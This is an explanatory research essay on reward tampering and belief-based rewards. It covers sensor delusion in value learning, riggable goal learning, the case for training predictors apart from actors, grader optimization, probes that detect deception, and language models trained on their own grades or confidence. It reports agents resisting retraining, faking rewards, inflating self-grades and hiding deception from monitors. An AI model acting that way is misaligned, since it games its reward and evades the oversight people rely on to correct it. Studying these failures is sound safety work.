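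An agent that considers how changes will affect its later actions may have a motive to preserve its predictive model (Everitt and colleagues, Claim 8). This motive can apply to legitimate retraining as well as harmful edits. Two models may represent the same belief in opposite ways. For 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area, one might use (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). If retraining changes the representation and the reward function stays the same, the agent will be rewarded for the wrong outcome. An agent that foresees this may resist the retraining unless its developers also update the reward function.

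According to Claim 9, agents that ignore such changes have no motive to influence the predictive model. If the edit took no time, the agent in the table would score both plans at 6. It wouldn't resist retraining, but it also wouldn't try to protect the model from accidents. Everitt and Hutter had earlier called the two kinds of planning "self-corruption aware" and "self-corruption unaware".

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. If engineers inspect the model and shut the agent down when they find certain beliefs, the agent may have a reason to change the model. Claim 9 also assumes that the agent does not plan to use future versions of the model as evidence about the world. The wider analysis assumes discrete time steps and clearly defined channels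 for actions and observations.

Everitt and colleagues derive the claims from causal diagrams. If no causal path leads from an action through the predictive model to the reward the agent counts, changing the model can't increase that reward. A path shows only that a motive is possible, which is why they write in Claim 8 that the agent "may" want to preserve the model.

Whether a real algorithm meets these conditions depends on how it learns. Ordinary actor-critic training uses the rewards the agent receives, so an actor that happened to edit its model and earned more reward would learn to do so again. An agent scores plans by its current model only if it is designed to. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some versions of SARSA may naturally consider later changes, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them. SARSA's target uses the action the agent takes next, which a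 change may affect, whereas Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will take the highest-rated action.

### Misread belief states

Even if the agent has no motive to change its predictive model, the reward function may misinterpret that model. In a neural network, the belief state is a vector of numbers with no labels. If the reward function interprets some vectors wrongly, the agent can earn reward by reaching situations that produce them. Suppose the function correctly recognises a delivered diamond but also gives high reward for the belief state that arises when a diamond lies behind glass near the goal. The agent could then earn the reward by looking through the glass, without faking an observation or believing anything false.

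This resembles an actor choosing inputs that its critic overestimates, except that the error is in the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function could in principle learn the correct interpretation, because the agent has no incentive to disturb the relationship between states and belief states. But the representation may still change if developers keep training the predictive model.

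The belief state must also contain the relevant information. It can't contain more than the history of observations and actions reveals, and training a model to forecast observations doesn't teach it to represent progress that will never affect them. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which would encourage the agent to produce evidence of success. But as the threshold example shows, if the reward continues for as long as the agent remains confident, the agent has an incentive to stop checking once it passes the threshold.

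They also consider rewards based on the full history of observations and actions. If a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, the reward function can give reward only for that sequence, so fakes bring no reward. In the diamond grid, the agent would have to go up, go right and stop. But a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly.

### Learning the goal from rewards

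A reward function based on an agent's beliefs still has to define success. In value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, the agent learns that definition too. It starts with a probability C(u) for each possible utility function u and treats observed rewards as evidence about which one is correct.

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs can have a motive to produce misleading evidence. In one chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. The correct utility function, u₁, assigns −1 to losing, while the mistaken u₂ assigns it +1. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. The agent believes u₁ is correct with probability 2/3 and u₂ with probability 1/3.

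Suppose the agent deliberately loses and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives a lost game a utility of 1, so the agent concludes that u₂ is correct and that losing was worth 1. Playing on is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose. Without further restrictions, a value-learning agent of this kind behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that maximises its sensor reading.

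The manipulation works because it violates conservation of expected evidence. The agent knows before it acts that its probability for u₂ will rise from 1/3 to 1. Its updating formula assumes that the reward reflects the true utility, although the agent can predict that the sensor will read 1 regardless of the true utility.

Everitt and Hutter could have changed the formula to allow for tampering, but designers would then have to specify how each state of the world distorts the sensor. Instead, they restrict the agent's actions. Let B(r|s) be the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, and let C(r|s) be the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

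B(r|s) = C(r|s)

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. In the chess example, C gives a reward of 1 after a loss a probability of 1/3. With the altered sensor, B gives it a probability of 1, so the agent may not take that action.

For any permitted action, the average updated probability of each utility function equals its starting probability. The value of the action then simplifies to

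V(a) = Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by changing it. An honest loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent could usually reach only states with an accurate sensor. The constraint still allows some delusion, because a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where the expected reward is 0. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it remains an open question how to build the two sets of probabilities so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate.

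The same paper identifies a gap in Hibbard's argument. An agent's model of the world can include its own sensor, and a utility function defined on the model may assign high utility to a high sensor reading. An agent with that utility function would choose self-delusion even if its beliefs were perfectly accurate. To rule this out, the utility function must depend only on the world outside the sensor.

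### When the agent can influence what it learns

Conserving the average belief does not prevent every kind of manipulation when the agent is learning its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks for advice. Becoming a banker earns 10 by the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 by the doctor's.

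| What the parents would answer | Can asking a different parent change the expected goal? | Is there a correct goal that does not depend on whom the child asks? |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | No | Yes |
| Each answers independently, with equal probability | No | No |
| The mother always "banker", the father always "doctor" | Yes | No |

If the parents always agree, the child learns a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. If the mother always recommends banking and the father medicine, the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, which makes the process riggable. The child may even sacrifice reward to do so. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 0.5 under either reward function. The child would still ask her and earn 9.5 instead of 1.

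If the parents answer independently, the banker's goal has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is therefore unriggable, although the child's choice of parent may still change the answer.

Another example from the same paper shows how an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expected goal is the same, but the agent now earns reward when its own side loses. If it would win half its games when it tries to win and could lose nearly all of them on purpose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to almost 1.

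Conservation of expected evidence constrains the probability of each goal, but the agent can still benefit from getting each goal in the situation where it is easiest to achieve. Uninfluenceable learning prevents this because the correct goal depends only on the environment. Armstrong and colleagues prove that all uninfluenceable learning is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

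Their counterfactual remedy is to have the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. If the default is to ask the father, the child uses his answer even when asking the mother, and so gains nothing by choosing which parent to ask. However, a child who asks the mother has to predict the father's answer. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore a real correction that it would not have received under the default policy. They also warn that an agent with no motive to distort its goal may still want more information about that goal and could, for example, interrogate its user by force.

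### Is a critic a belief-based reward?

A critic's value estimate is a kind of belief about future reward, and it often takes the agent's belief state as input. When a bootstrapping actor moves into a new belief state b′, its score includes γV̂(b′), so in that sense the actor earns reward for a belief.

With a correct critic, looking also doesn't change the actor's value estimate on average unless the information helps it choose a better action, in which case the increase in value is real. This property is similar to conservation of expected evidence. In the earlier corridor example, an agent that assigned a probability of 0.8 to being in the second cell had a value estimate of 0.98. If a free glance revealed its position, the estimate would change to 1 or 0.9, which still averages 0.98. A learned critic may lack this property. If it estimated the value of the uncertain state at 0.9, the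 agent would get an average bonus of 0.08 for looking, even though what it could achieve hadn't changed.

The main difference is what happens after an error. Suppose a cleaning robot covers its camera, and a faulty predictive model becomes certain that the dirty room is clean. If the robot's reward equals its credence, it now earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, a perfectly accurate critic will estimate the value at 10, and the TD error will be

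1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0

The critic predicts the reward correctly, but the reward is based on a false belief, so improving the critic can't help. If the reward depended on the actual state of the room, staying in the dirty room would earn 0, and continued training would correct an estimate of 10, as it did for the agent waiting in front of the closed box.

The critic's estimates also cancel when the actor sums TD errors over a complete episode with the ordinary discount, but belief-based rewards accumulate at every step. A designer can make these rewards cancel by using the credence as a potential. The robot then receives 0.9 when its credence rises from 0 to 1 and loses 0.1 per step while the credence stays at 1. If the false belief lasts forever, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The robot gains nothing overall from deceiving itself, but it needs another reward for cleaning the room.

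## Should beliefs be trained separately from actions?

Potential-based shaping prevents a robot from gaining any lasting benefit from a false belief, but it doesn't correct the belief. Another approach is to train the robot's predictive model only on prediction errors, so that reward trains its choice of actions but not its beliefs. Actor-critic systems already separate value estimation from action in this way. Abram Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, argues that any system that learns while it acts may need this separation.

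### Why action has to borrow its learning signal

Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of using feedback to improve a strategy. For predictions, the feedback includes the correct answer. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast should have been higher. Demski describes this as getting the gradient, the direction in which to change, "for free".

Feedback on actions is less informative than feedback on beliefs. Suppose a shopkeeper raises prices and makes £100 profit that day. She doesn't know what she would have earned at the old prices, and much of the profit may come from last month's advertising, so she can't tell whether to raise prices again or lower them. In Demski's account, a system learns to act by learning to predict expected value and then judging actions by that prediction. Even the actor-critic algorithms that researchers call "model-free"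 because they never predict observations contain a predictor of this kind.

REINFORCE looks like a counterexample because it learns from returns without a critic. Demski accepts that it largely avoids the problem, since undeserved credit averages out over many trials. But learning is much noisier and, as far as he can tell, requires returning to the same situations repeatedly. GRPO fits this description, since it compares repeated answers to the same question instead of using a critic. Some decisions, such as whether to move to another city, can't be repeated dozens of times.

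Demski names evolution as a clearer exception. Natural selection improves behaviour directly, through reproductive success, without predicting anything. But an animal can't learn from that signal within its own lifetime, because selection works partly through its death. Programmers who imitate evolution have to decide what to select for, so their learning signal again comes from somewhere else.

### Parasites in the bucket brigade

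Demski's reason for protecting the predictor comes from an early failure in AI. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on learning classifier systems, programs made of many small rules. The bucket brigade was an early scheme for sharing credit among these rules. A rule that produced a good result received credit and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same in turn.

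The scheme supported chains of useful rules, but it also rewarded parasites, which are rules that activate useful ones without contributing anything. Suppose a rule that opens a door receives a reward of 10 and passes 5 back to whichever rule activated it. One rule recognises the door and would activate the opener, but a parasite activates the opener a moment earlier and collects the 5. Removing the parasite would not change the system's behaviour, but the rewards it collects give it more and more influence.

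Some researchers responded by evolving complete sets of rules and judging each set by its overall result, which meant the system could not learn while it acted. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in neural networks, later provided a sound way to pass credit along a chain by calculating how much a small change in each part would affect the result.

If a belief gained influence whenever the agent earned reward, a comforting belief could also become a parasite, gaining influence from good decisions to which it contributed nothing. Demski concludes that we seem to need an "incorruptible" predictive layer, which learns only from prediction and supplies the learning signal for the layer that acts.

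Demski is not happy with this conclusion. A predictor with limited computing power has to focus on what matters, which depends on the agent's goals. A robot crossing a road, for example, should model the cars in more detail than the leaves on the trees. But letting goals influence the predictor risks corrupting it. Demski also finds the design theoretically awkward, because a system that maximises utility in one part and accuracy in another looks like two agents with different goals. Classical decision theory can derive the need for probabilities from the pursuit of utility, but machine learning seems to need beliefs before it can learn to pursue anything.

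Demski gives the status of his post as "slightly crazy" and calls this part conjectural. He also suggests that learning through models always leaves an agent blind to some effects of its actions, but doesn't give this a high probability. His argument explains why a separate predictor is useful, but doesn't prove that a single learning process must fail.

### Learning not to see the spider

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021) illustrates what could go wrong if beliefs and actions were not trained separately. He imagines redesigning a human brain so that, whenever something very bad happens, backpropagation changes every synapse in whatever way makes the bad event less likely. Ned, who has this brain, goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The update makes camping less appealing, as the designer intended. It also makes Ned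 less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

An update that reduces expected distress can change Ned's beliefs as readily as his actions. Suppose his expected distress is 10 × g × o × c, where g is his tendency to go camping, o his tendency to open his eyes, and c his visual system's confidence that the shape is a spider. If each is 0.9, lowering any one of them by 0.1 reduces the distress by 0.81. Lowering g keeps Ned away from spiders, but lowering c only makes him less likely to recognize one that is there. A similar error occurs in actor-critic learning when the actor's loss updates the critic's parameters, which a stop-gradient can prevent.

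Byrnes points out that much of the brain seems to learn from something other than the main reward signal. Low-level sensory processing appears to learn purely by prediction. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward signals, appear not to learn at all. If reward trained them, they would be learning to maximise a signal that they produce.

Separate signals can also help within the part that acts. A young songbird should sing as well as it can, but the worse it sings, the more it should practise. A single reward for good singing would discourage practice in the birds that need it most. According to Byrnes, songbirds evolved separate signals for controlling the notes and for choosing when to practise. The brain region that controls the notes gets more reward when the song is better, while the region that controls how the bird spends its time gets more reward for practising when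 the song is bad.

His title answers "Reward is Enough", a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. He considers the paper's claim trivial if it means that an outer process such as evolution can produce intelligence by maximising reward, but mostly false if it means that one reward signal can train everything an animal learns during its life.

### Can an agent accept being built this way?

Demski worried that an agent might want to escape from the division. Byrnes replied that an agent can understand the division and endorse it. He says he would enjoy having access to the chess program AlphaZero and wouldn't mind that it doesn't share his hopes for world peace. Similarly, if he could edit his own brain, he wouldn't make his visual system maximise the reward that drives his decisions, because he wants to see accurately. Any goal that depends on the outside world gives an agent a similar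 reason to want accurate beliefs. This fits Everitt and colleagues' finding that an agent may have a motive to preserve its predictive model.

Byrnes also admits that separately trained parts may work against each other. In one example, he knows a narrow footbridge is safe, but his brainstem reacts with fear and he turns back. His more serious example is an advanced AI that designs solar panels and reports on its work. If the same reward trains both activities, the system may choose its words to get the design approved. Byrnes would therefore train the choice of words with a separate signal for clear and honest communication, though he says he has no specific plan for this. The planning part might then try to trick or hack the reporting part.

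Early in training the planner is not competent enough to do this, and late in training it may endorse the arrangement. Byrnes calls any gap between these stages the "Fraught Valley". He suggests narrowing it by making the oversight systems harder to corrupt and by installing good motivations early. But some motivations depend on concepts such as people or objective reality, and a system that learns its world model from scratch lacks these concepts at the start.

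### Motivated reasoning as a test

People often believe what suits them, which is odd if the human brain protects its beliefs from reward. Scott Alexander proposes an explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Recognising a lion is frightening, so a visual cortex that learned from pleasure and pain would learn not to recognise lions. He infers that the brain has behavioural regions, which this kind of learning improves, and epistemic regions, which it would damage.

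Many tasks involve both belief and action. Turning your head to check whether a yellow blob is a lion is an action, but its purpose is to learn something. So is opening a budgeting program to see how far behind you are on your taxes, which many people put off. Alexander speculates that unfamiliar tasks such as taxes and politics are spread across regions that are open to reinforcement and regions that are not. If a task is 5% open to reinforcement, people can learn to avoid checking their taxes even though they can't convince themselves that they have paid them.

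In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander collected objections from readers, several of whom thought that ordinary reinforcement learning could explain the lion, since being eaten is much worse than being frightened. On this view, people avoid tax letters because the penalty comes later. Suppose opening a letter causes 5 units of distress, ignoring it leads to a fine that causes 20, and each month of delay reduces the weight of the fine by 10%. A fine due in 12 months counts as about 5.6 units, so opening the letter is better, but a fine due in 24 months counts as about 1.6, so ignoring the letter is better.

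Alexander replies with the case of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. The investor feels good on seeing a green arrow and bad on seeing a red one, and is never punished later for mistaking one for the other. Yet the investor doesn't start to see red arrows as green. Delayed punishment can't explain this, so it is his best evidence that perception is protected. He allows another explanation, that any change large enough to make a red arrow look green would also damage the rest of the investor's vision.

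A reader, Fox, argues that the original reasoning misunderstands reinforcement learning. An agent compares the actions available in its current situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so reward could in principle teach the visual cortex to recognise lions. The argument still works when the agent can't see the situation directly, as long as its beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Fox suspects that people leave tax letters unopened because the pain of opening them outweighs what they expect to gain. Alexander doubts that the parts of his brain share information so well. While on a diet, he walked through a friend's kitchen and let himself look for brownies, but only at the part of the counter where they were least likely to be.

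Another reader, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, attributed the bias to attention. On this account, thoughts come to mind in order of their score, which is the probability that a thought is right multiplied by its value if right. A welcome idea with a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10 scores 2, while a dull one with a probability of 0.8 and a value of 1 scores 0.8. The welcome idea comes to mind first even though the estimate of its probability is accurate.

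Byrnes added that the region that directs visual attention seems to have its own reward signal, which is high when something scary or exciting happens. This partly answers Demski's worry about practical relevance. A lion with a value of −100 can attract more attention than a banana with a value of +5, without the negative value making the agent less likely to believe the lion is there. The agent's goals then influence what it examines, while its conclusions depend on the evidence.

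Self-deception may also be useful, since people argue more persuasively for what they believe. Alexander thinks this explains why the bias exists but not how the brain produces it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, so it would be hard for evolution to add a special mechanism for biased belief, whereas reinforcement learning was already there. Another reader pointed out that ignorance won't save you from a lion but can change the outcome in social life, where you may escape a neighbour's lecture by not meeting their eye.

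All this evidence consists of anecdotes and thought experiments, and much of it concerns avoiding information. Separate training wouldn't prevent this avoidance, because a reward-trained actor can still choose which evidence reaches a predictor that learns only from prediction errors, as with the agent in front of the closed box.

### Would a planner fool its own evaluator?

Even an evaluator that learns only to be accurate makes mistakes. Suppose an agent wants a million dollars. One part proposes plans, a predictive model forecasts their results, and a learned value function scores the forecasts. The agent could alter its memory to believe it is rich, but this plan would score badly. Editing the model scored badly in the same way for the diamond-pushing agent that judged plans by its current model. The agent could also print counterfeit notes. If the value function has never learned to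 distinguish them from real ones, this plan will score well even though the predictive model forecasts its result accurately.

Writers on AI alignment agree more about the first plan than the second. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) argue that some designs make plans like the second almost inevitable. They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to value hard work. The other wants only plans that his mother would rate highly, and as he gets smarter he finds flaws in her ratings. For example, she is attracted to the gym teacher, so she unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. Turner calls the second child's motivation "grader optimization", meaning that a high score is the agent's main or only aim.

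The danger grows with the number of plans the agent compares, for the same reason that the highest of ten noisy value estimates tends to be too high. Suppose one plan in a million receives an enormous score by mistake. An agent that considers three random plans has a 0.0003% chance of finding one. The chance rises to about 1% with 10,000 plans and about 63% with a million, and a search through every possible plan is certain to find one.

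Turner doesn't think realistic agents search this way. People usually consider a few plans, which come from habits that have worked before. One commenter added that an agent able to predict the results of its own planning methods would reject an exhaustive search, because it would foresee that the search would select a plan that fools its evaluator. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, has no reason to choose a plan that only appears to produce them.

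Another commenter replied that an agent that considers a few plans still picks the one that scores best. People do this, the commenter argued, and still fall for cults and invent dangerous ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might also need to search as much as a society does. Turner attributed many of the human cases to other people who spread ideas for their own benefit, but accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought.

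Adding randomness to plan selection doesn't necessarily help when a plan is misjudged. One participant argued that planners facing uncertainty should choose among good plans with some randomness instead of always taking the highest score. But if a misjudged plan scores ten points more than the only alternative, a standard softmax rule with a temperature of 1 still chooses it more than 99.99% of the time.

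The dispute also concerns how the actor learns to propose plans. Suppose the critic scores blue diamonds higher than equally valuable white ones. During training, its feedback reinforces collecting blue diamonds more strongly, which teaches the actor to favour blue. Those who expect exploitation think that a sufficiently flexible actor may therefore paint its diamonds if it later finds a bucket of blue paint. It could do this without inspecting the critic or detecting its error.

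Their opponents reply that training strengthens whatever led to good scores in the situations the agent reached. If the agent never printed money in training, the critic's high value estimate for counterfeit notes never influenced the agent. A thought such as "What would my value function overrate?" doesn't help with the current goal of earning money, so it would receive a negative TD error and become less common.

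| | Case for expecting exploitation | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A capable agent compares many varied plans, including some unlike those in training | The agent considers a few plans, mostly similar to ones that worked before |
| Gradients | Feedback teaches the actor the critic's biases, which it may apply in new situations | Errors in situations the agent never reached have no effect on the actor |
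| Self-knowledge | The actor can absorb a bias without knowing about it | An agent that understands its own planning will avoid methods likely to fool it |

Whether the critic's errors about situations the agent hasn't visited can influence the actor depends partly on the algorithm. The argument that the critic gave no feedback on counterfeit money is strongest when the actor learns only from actions the agent has tried. It is much weaker for DDPG and for training on imagined rollouts, where the critic can also steer the actor towards untried actions.

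The experiments in which language models exploited a frozen critic or a process reward model show that training can lead a model to exploit an evaluator's errors by rewarding outputs that the evaluator overrates. They don't show whether a trained agent would look for other errors when it plans.

*Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that human preferences may largely be the value estimates of a critic in the brain. The essay notes that if the critic rewarded thoughts of success, the agent could reward itself by daydreaming, so the critic has to distinguish imagining a result from planning to achieve it. A commenter objected that heroin would excite the brain's reward system even in someone who doesn't currently want to take it. On this view, some of a person's values lie in the actor, which has learned from that person's history. The author answered that people who avoid heroin also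 predict withdrawal and addiction, which the critic rates very badly. Both explanations fit the example, but only the commenter's implies that an actor can fail to pursue something its critic would rate highly.

Byrnes questioned how much Turner's distinction would help a programmer. An agent that directly values diamonds, as it understands them, may make something the programmer wouldn't count as a diamond. The programmer would see an exploited error in what the agent considers a clever way to make diamonds.

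### Beliefs that reward can read but not rewrite

Byrnes has applied the idea of separate training to rewards that depend on an agent's internal states. For example, developers could use a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal signals, and lower the reward when the probe detects deception. The usual objection is that training would teach the network to hide its deception from the probe. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts this objection for straightforward training of language models, but argues that the human brain partly avoids the problem.

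People can feel good or bad because of what they believe about a distant friend, so their reward depends on their beliefs. Byrnes thinks the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. In his simplified model, desires are a learned linear function that scores thoughts. News that a friend is suffering changes the reward, and the reward changes the desires, but no gradient runs from the reward back into the belief. Wishing that the friend were well therefore doesn't directly make someone believe that the friend is well.

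Training beliefs separately from actions still leaves indirect ways to manipulate value estimates. Byrnes conjectures that some autistic adults find eye contact so overwhelming that, from childhood, they learn to direct their attention away from whatever triggers the reaction. In his account, they still understand that another person is angry, but this belief no longer produces the usual feeling. The belief stays accurate while its connection to desire weakens.

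In February 2026, Byrnes added a correction to the essay. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. Predictive learning wouldn't create or favour the second plan, but if the agent tries it, the reward will make that plan more likely. If the plan starts with a probability of 1% and each round of training doubles its odds, it will be the agent's most likely choice after seven rounds. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn some reward and lead training towards one that avoids it completely. Byrnes still considers this setup much less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model, because reward can't directly reshape everything the agent has learned about the world.

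The arrangement also depends on the predictive model doing nothing except predicting. If the model contained a planner with its own goals, that planner might propose plans that the value function would rate incorrectly. Byrnes considers this unlikely when programmers design the model as one part of a larger agent, because training would then search among models of the world rather than among all possible programs. He is more worried that the ordinary planner will pursue a harmful goal.

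It isn't clear how to build the separation into current networks. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader suggested gradient routing, a method that lets a training signal change only chosen parameters. Developers could then apply rewards from a probe only to the parameters that hold desires. But the reader noted that such parameters may not exist, and that creating them might make the network less capable.

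## What happens when language models are rewarded by their own judgement?

A language model uses largely the same parameters to produce its answers and to judge them, so rewarding one can easily change the other. Several research groups still use a model's own judgement as its reward, because checking answers otherwise requires experts, reference solutions or test programs. These groups have rewarded models for the grades they give their own answers, for their confidence, for agreement among their answers and for changes in their belief about the correct answer. The results depend heavily on whether something outside the model also affects the reward.

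### Grades that set the reward

Africa and Ting (2026) tested the simplest case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. An external score measured accuracy. For summaries, the score was ROUGE, which counts the words shared with a reference summary.

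| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

Their theory predicts that a model in the Selfgrade condition earns more by always giving itself the top grade than by first grading honestly even once. Grades run from 0 to 1, and honest ones average at most r, where r is less than 1. A model that always gives itself 1 earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it grades honestly once and then always gives itself 1, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r.

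The results after 500 rounds of training with REINFORCE fit the prediction. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition.

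The 0.55 is ordinary overconfidence, because grades in the Honest condition had no effect on reward, whether they were inflated or accurate. The remaining 0.37 is the effect of letting the grade set the reward, although part of it may come from lower accuracy rather than higher grades.

On film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating their grades sooner on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is less likely to earn a reward. But accuracy also limits how large the measured inflation can be. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so its inflation there couldn't exceed 0.25. Lower inflation on easier tasks therefore doesn't show that the models graded themselves more honestly.

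The Selfgrade condition has no outside check and doesn't reward correctness itself, so it is unsurprising that accuracy suffered. The experiment shows that models of this size can quickly learn to exploit such a reward, but they didn't have to find a way to tamper with anything, because the researchers had made the models' own grades the reward. Africa and Ting caution that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence decisions about deployment.

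### Confidence as the reward

A model can write any grade it likes, but its confidence can also be computed from the probabilities it assigns to each next token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used such a measure, self-certainty, as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. For a response of n tokens and a vocabulary of |V| possible tokens, self-certainty is

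−(1/(n|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| · pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. It measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score is the same whichever token is correct.

Intuitor has no outside check on its answers. It relies on the observation that models tend to be less confident when they lack the relevant knowledge, so confident answers are more often correct. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 maths problems with GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group, but rewarded self-certainty instead of correctness. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

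| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |

The smallest model at first produced repetitive text when given chat-style prompts, so some of its improvement came from learning to give a usable answer. Rewarding self-certainty also improved the 3B model's programming, although the model had trained only on maths. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% when it was rewarded for correct answers instead. The two rewards gave nearly equal programming scores for the 7B and 14B models.

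The result depended on how the training used the score. When a frozen copy of the original model computed self-certainty, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so adding text that is easy to predict can raise it. Models exploited the frozen critic of Li and colleagues in a similar way.

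The same training remained stable when the current model produced the scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the model prevents exploitation. After training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones, although its confidence had risen overall.

Maximising self-certainty directly, so that its gradient changed the model's probabilities, raised accuracy at first, but the model then collapsed. Intuitor instead treats each self-certainty score as a fixed number, as a stop-gradient does for an advantage estimate. GRPO also subtracts the group's average score, so an equal rise in confidence for every answer leaves the advantages unchanged. Training can still affect the scores, because making confident answers more likely also changes the parameters that determine confidence.

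Training can still fail when the scorer changes. With the original settings, the 7B model collapsed early in training. Before training, it tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. Zhao and colleagues stabilised training with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 answers per problem.

### Which measure of confidence?

Small differences in the measure can create very different incentives. For example, rewarding the log-probability of the whole response favours short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total log-probability of −1.05, while 100 such tokens have −10.5. When Zhao and colleagues used this reward, responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell.

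Dividing by length instead rewards adding predictable tokens. The average log-probability of the original 100 tokens is −0.105, but adding 900 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises it to −0.020. The model learned to write longer responses, and training became unstable.

Entropy minimisation rewards a model for being more certain of each next token. A model can reach the best possible score, zero entropy, by repeating one character with complete certainty. After a few updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B did almost exactly this, producing the same character regardless of the prompt. The 3B model initially improved about as much as it did with Intuitor, but its accuracy then declined steadily, whereas with Intuitor it stayed near its peak.

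Intuitor penalises the model being trained for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. The strength of this penalty had little effect on maths, but on LiveCodeBench the 3B model scored 8.1% without the penalty and 15.3% with the chosen strength. The penalty limits how far the trained model drifts from what it learned in pretraining, but it doesn't check whether answers are correct.

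### Agreement among a model's own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has a model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. Developers can therefore train the model on the questions they want answered, even if nobody knows the answers.

If six of eight attempts answer 12 and two answer 15, GRPO makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely, whichever is correct. If all eight attempts agree, they all receive the same reward and provide no further signal. A confidence reward can still distinguish between responses that reach the same answer.

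Zhao and colleagues compared rewarding a model for matching the majority vote of its own answers with rewarding it for matching the correct answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6% on MATH500 with either reward. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.6% and reached 47.2% with majority voting, 47.6% with Intuitor and 49.4% with correct answers.

The votes in a majority vote all come from the same model, so they provide no outside check, but the vote can still improve accuracy if the model's most common answer is usually correct. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions the most common answer is correct, and the model gives it 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer more often. Before training, a single attempt is correct 48% of the time. If the model learns to always give its most common answer, this rises to 70%.

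However, the model can no longer solve any of the other 30 questions. Before training, eight independent attempts at one of these questions had about an 83% chance of including a correct answer. Training has made the model's likeliest answers even likelier without adding information about which answers are true.

### When gains turn into collapse

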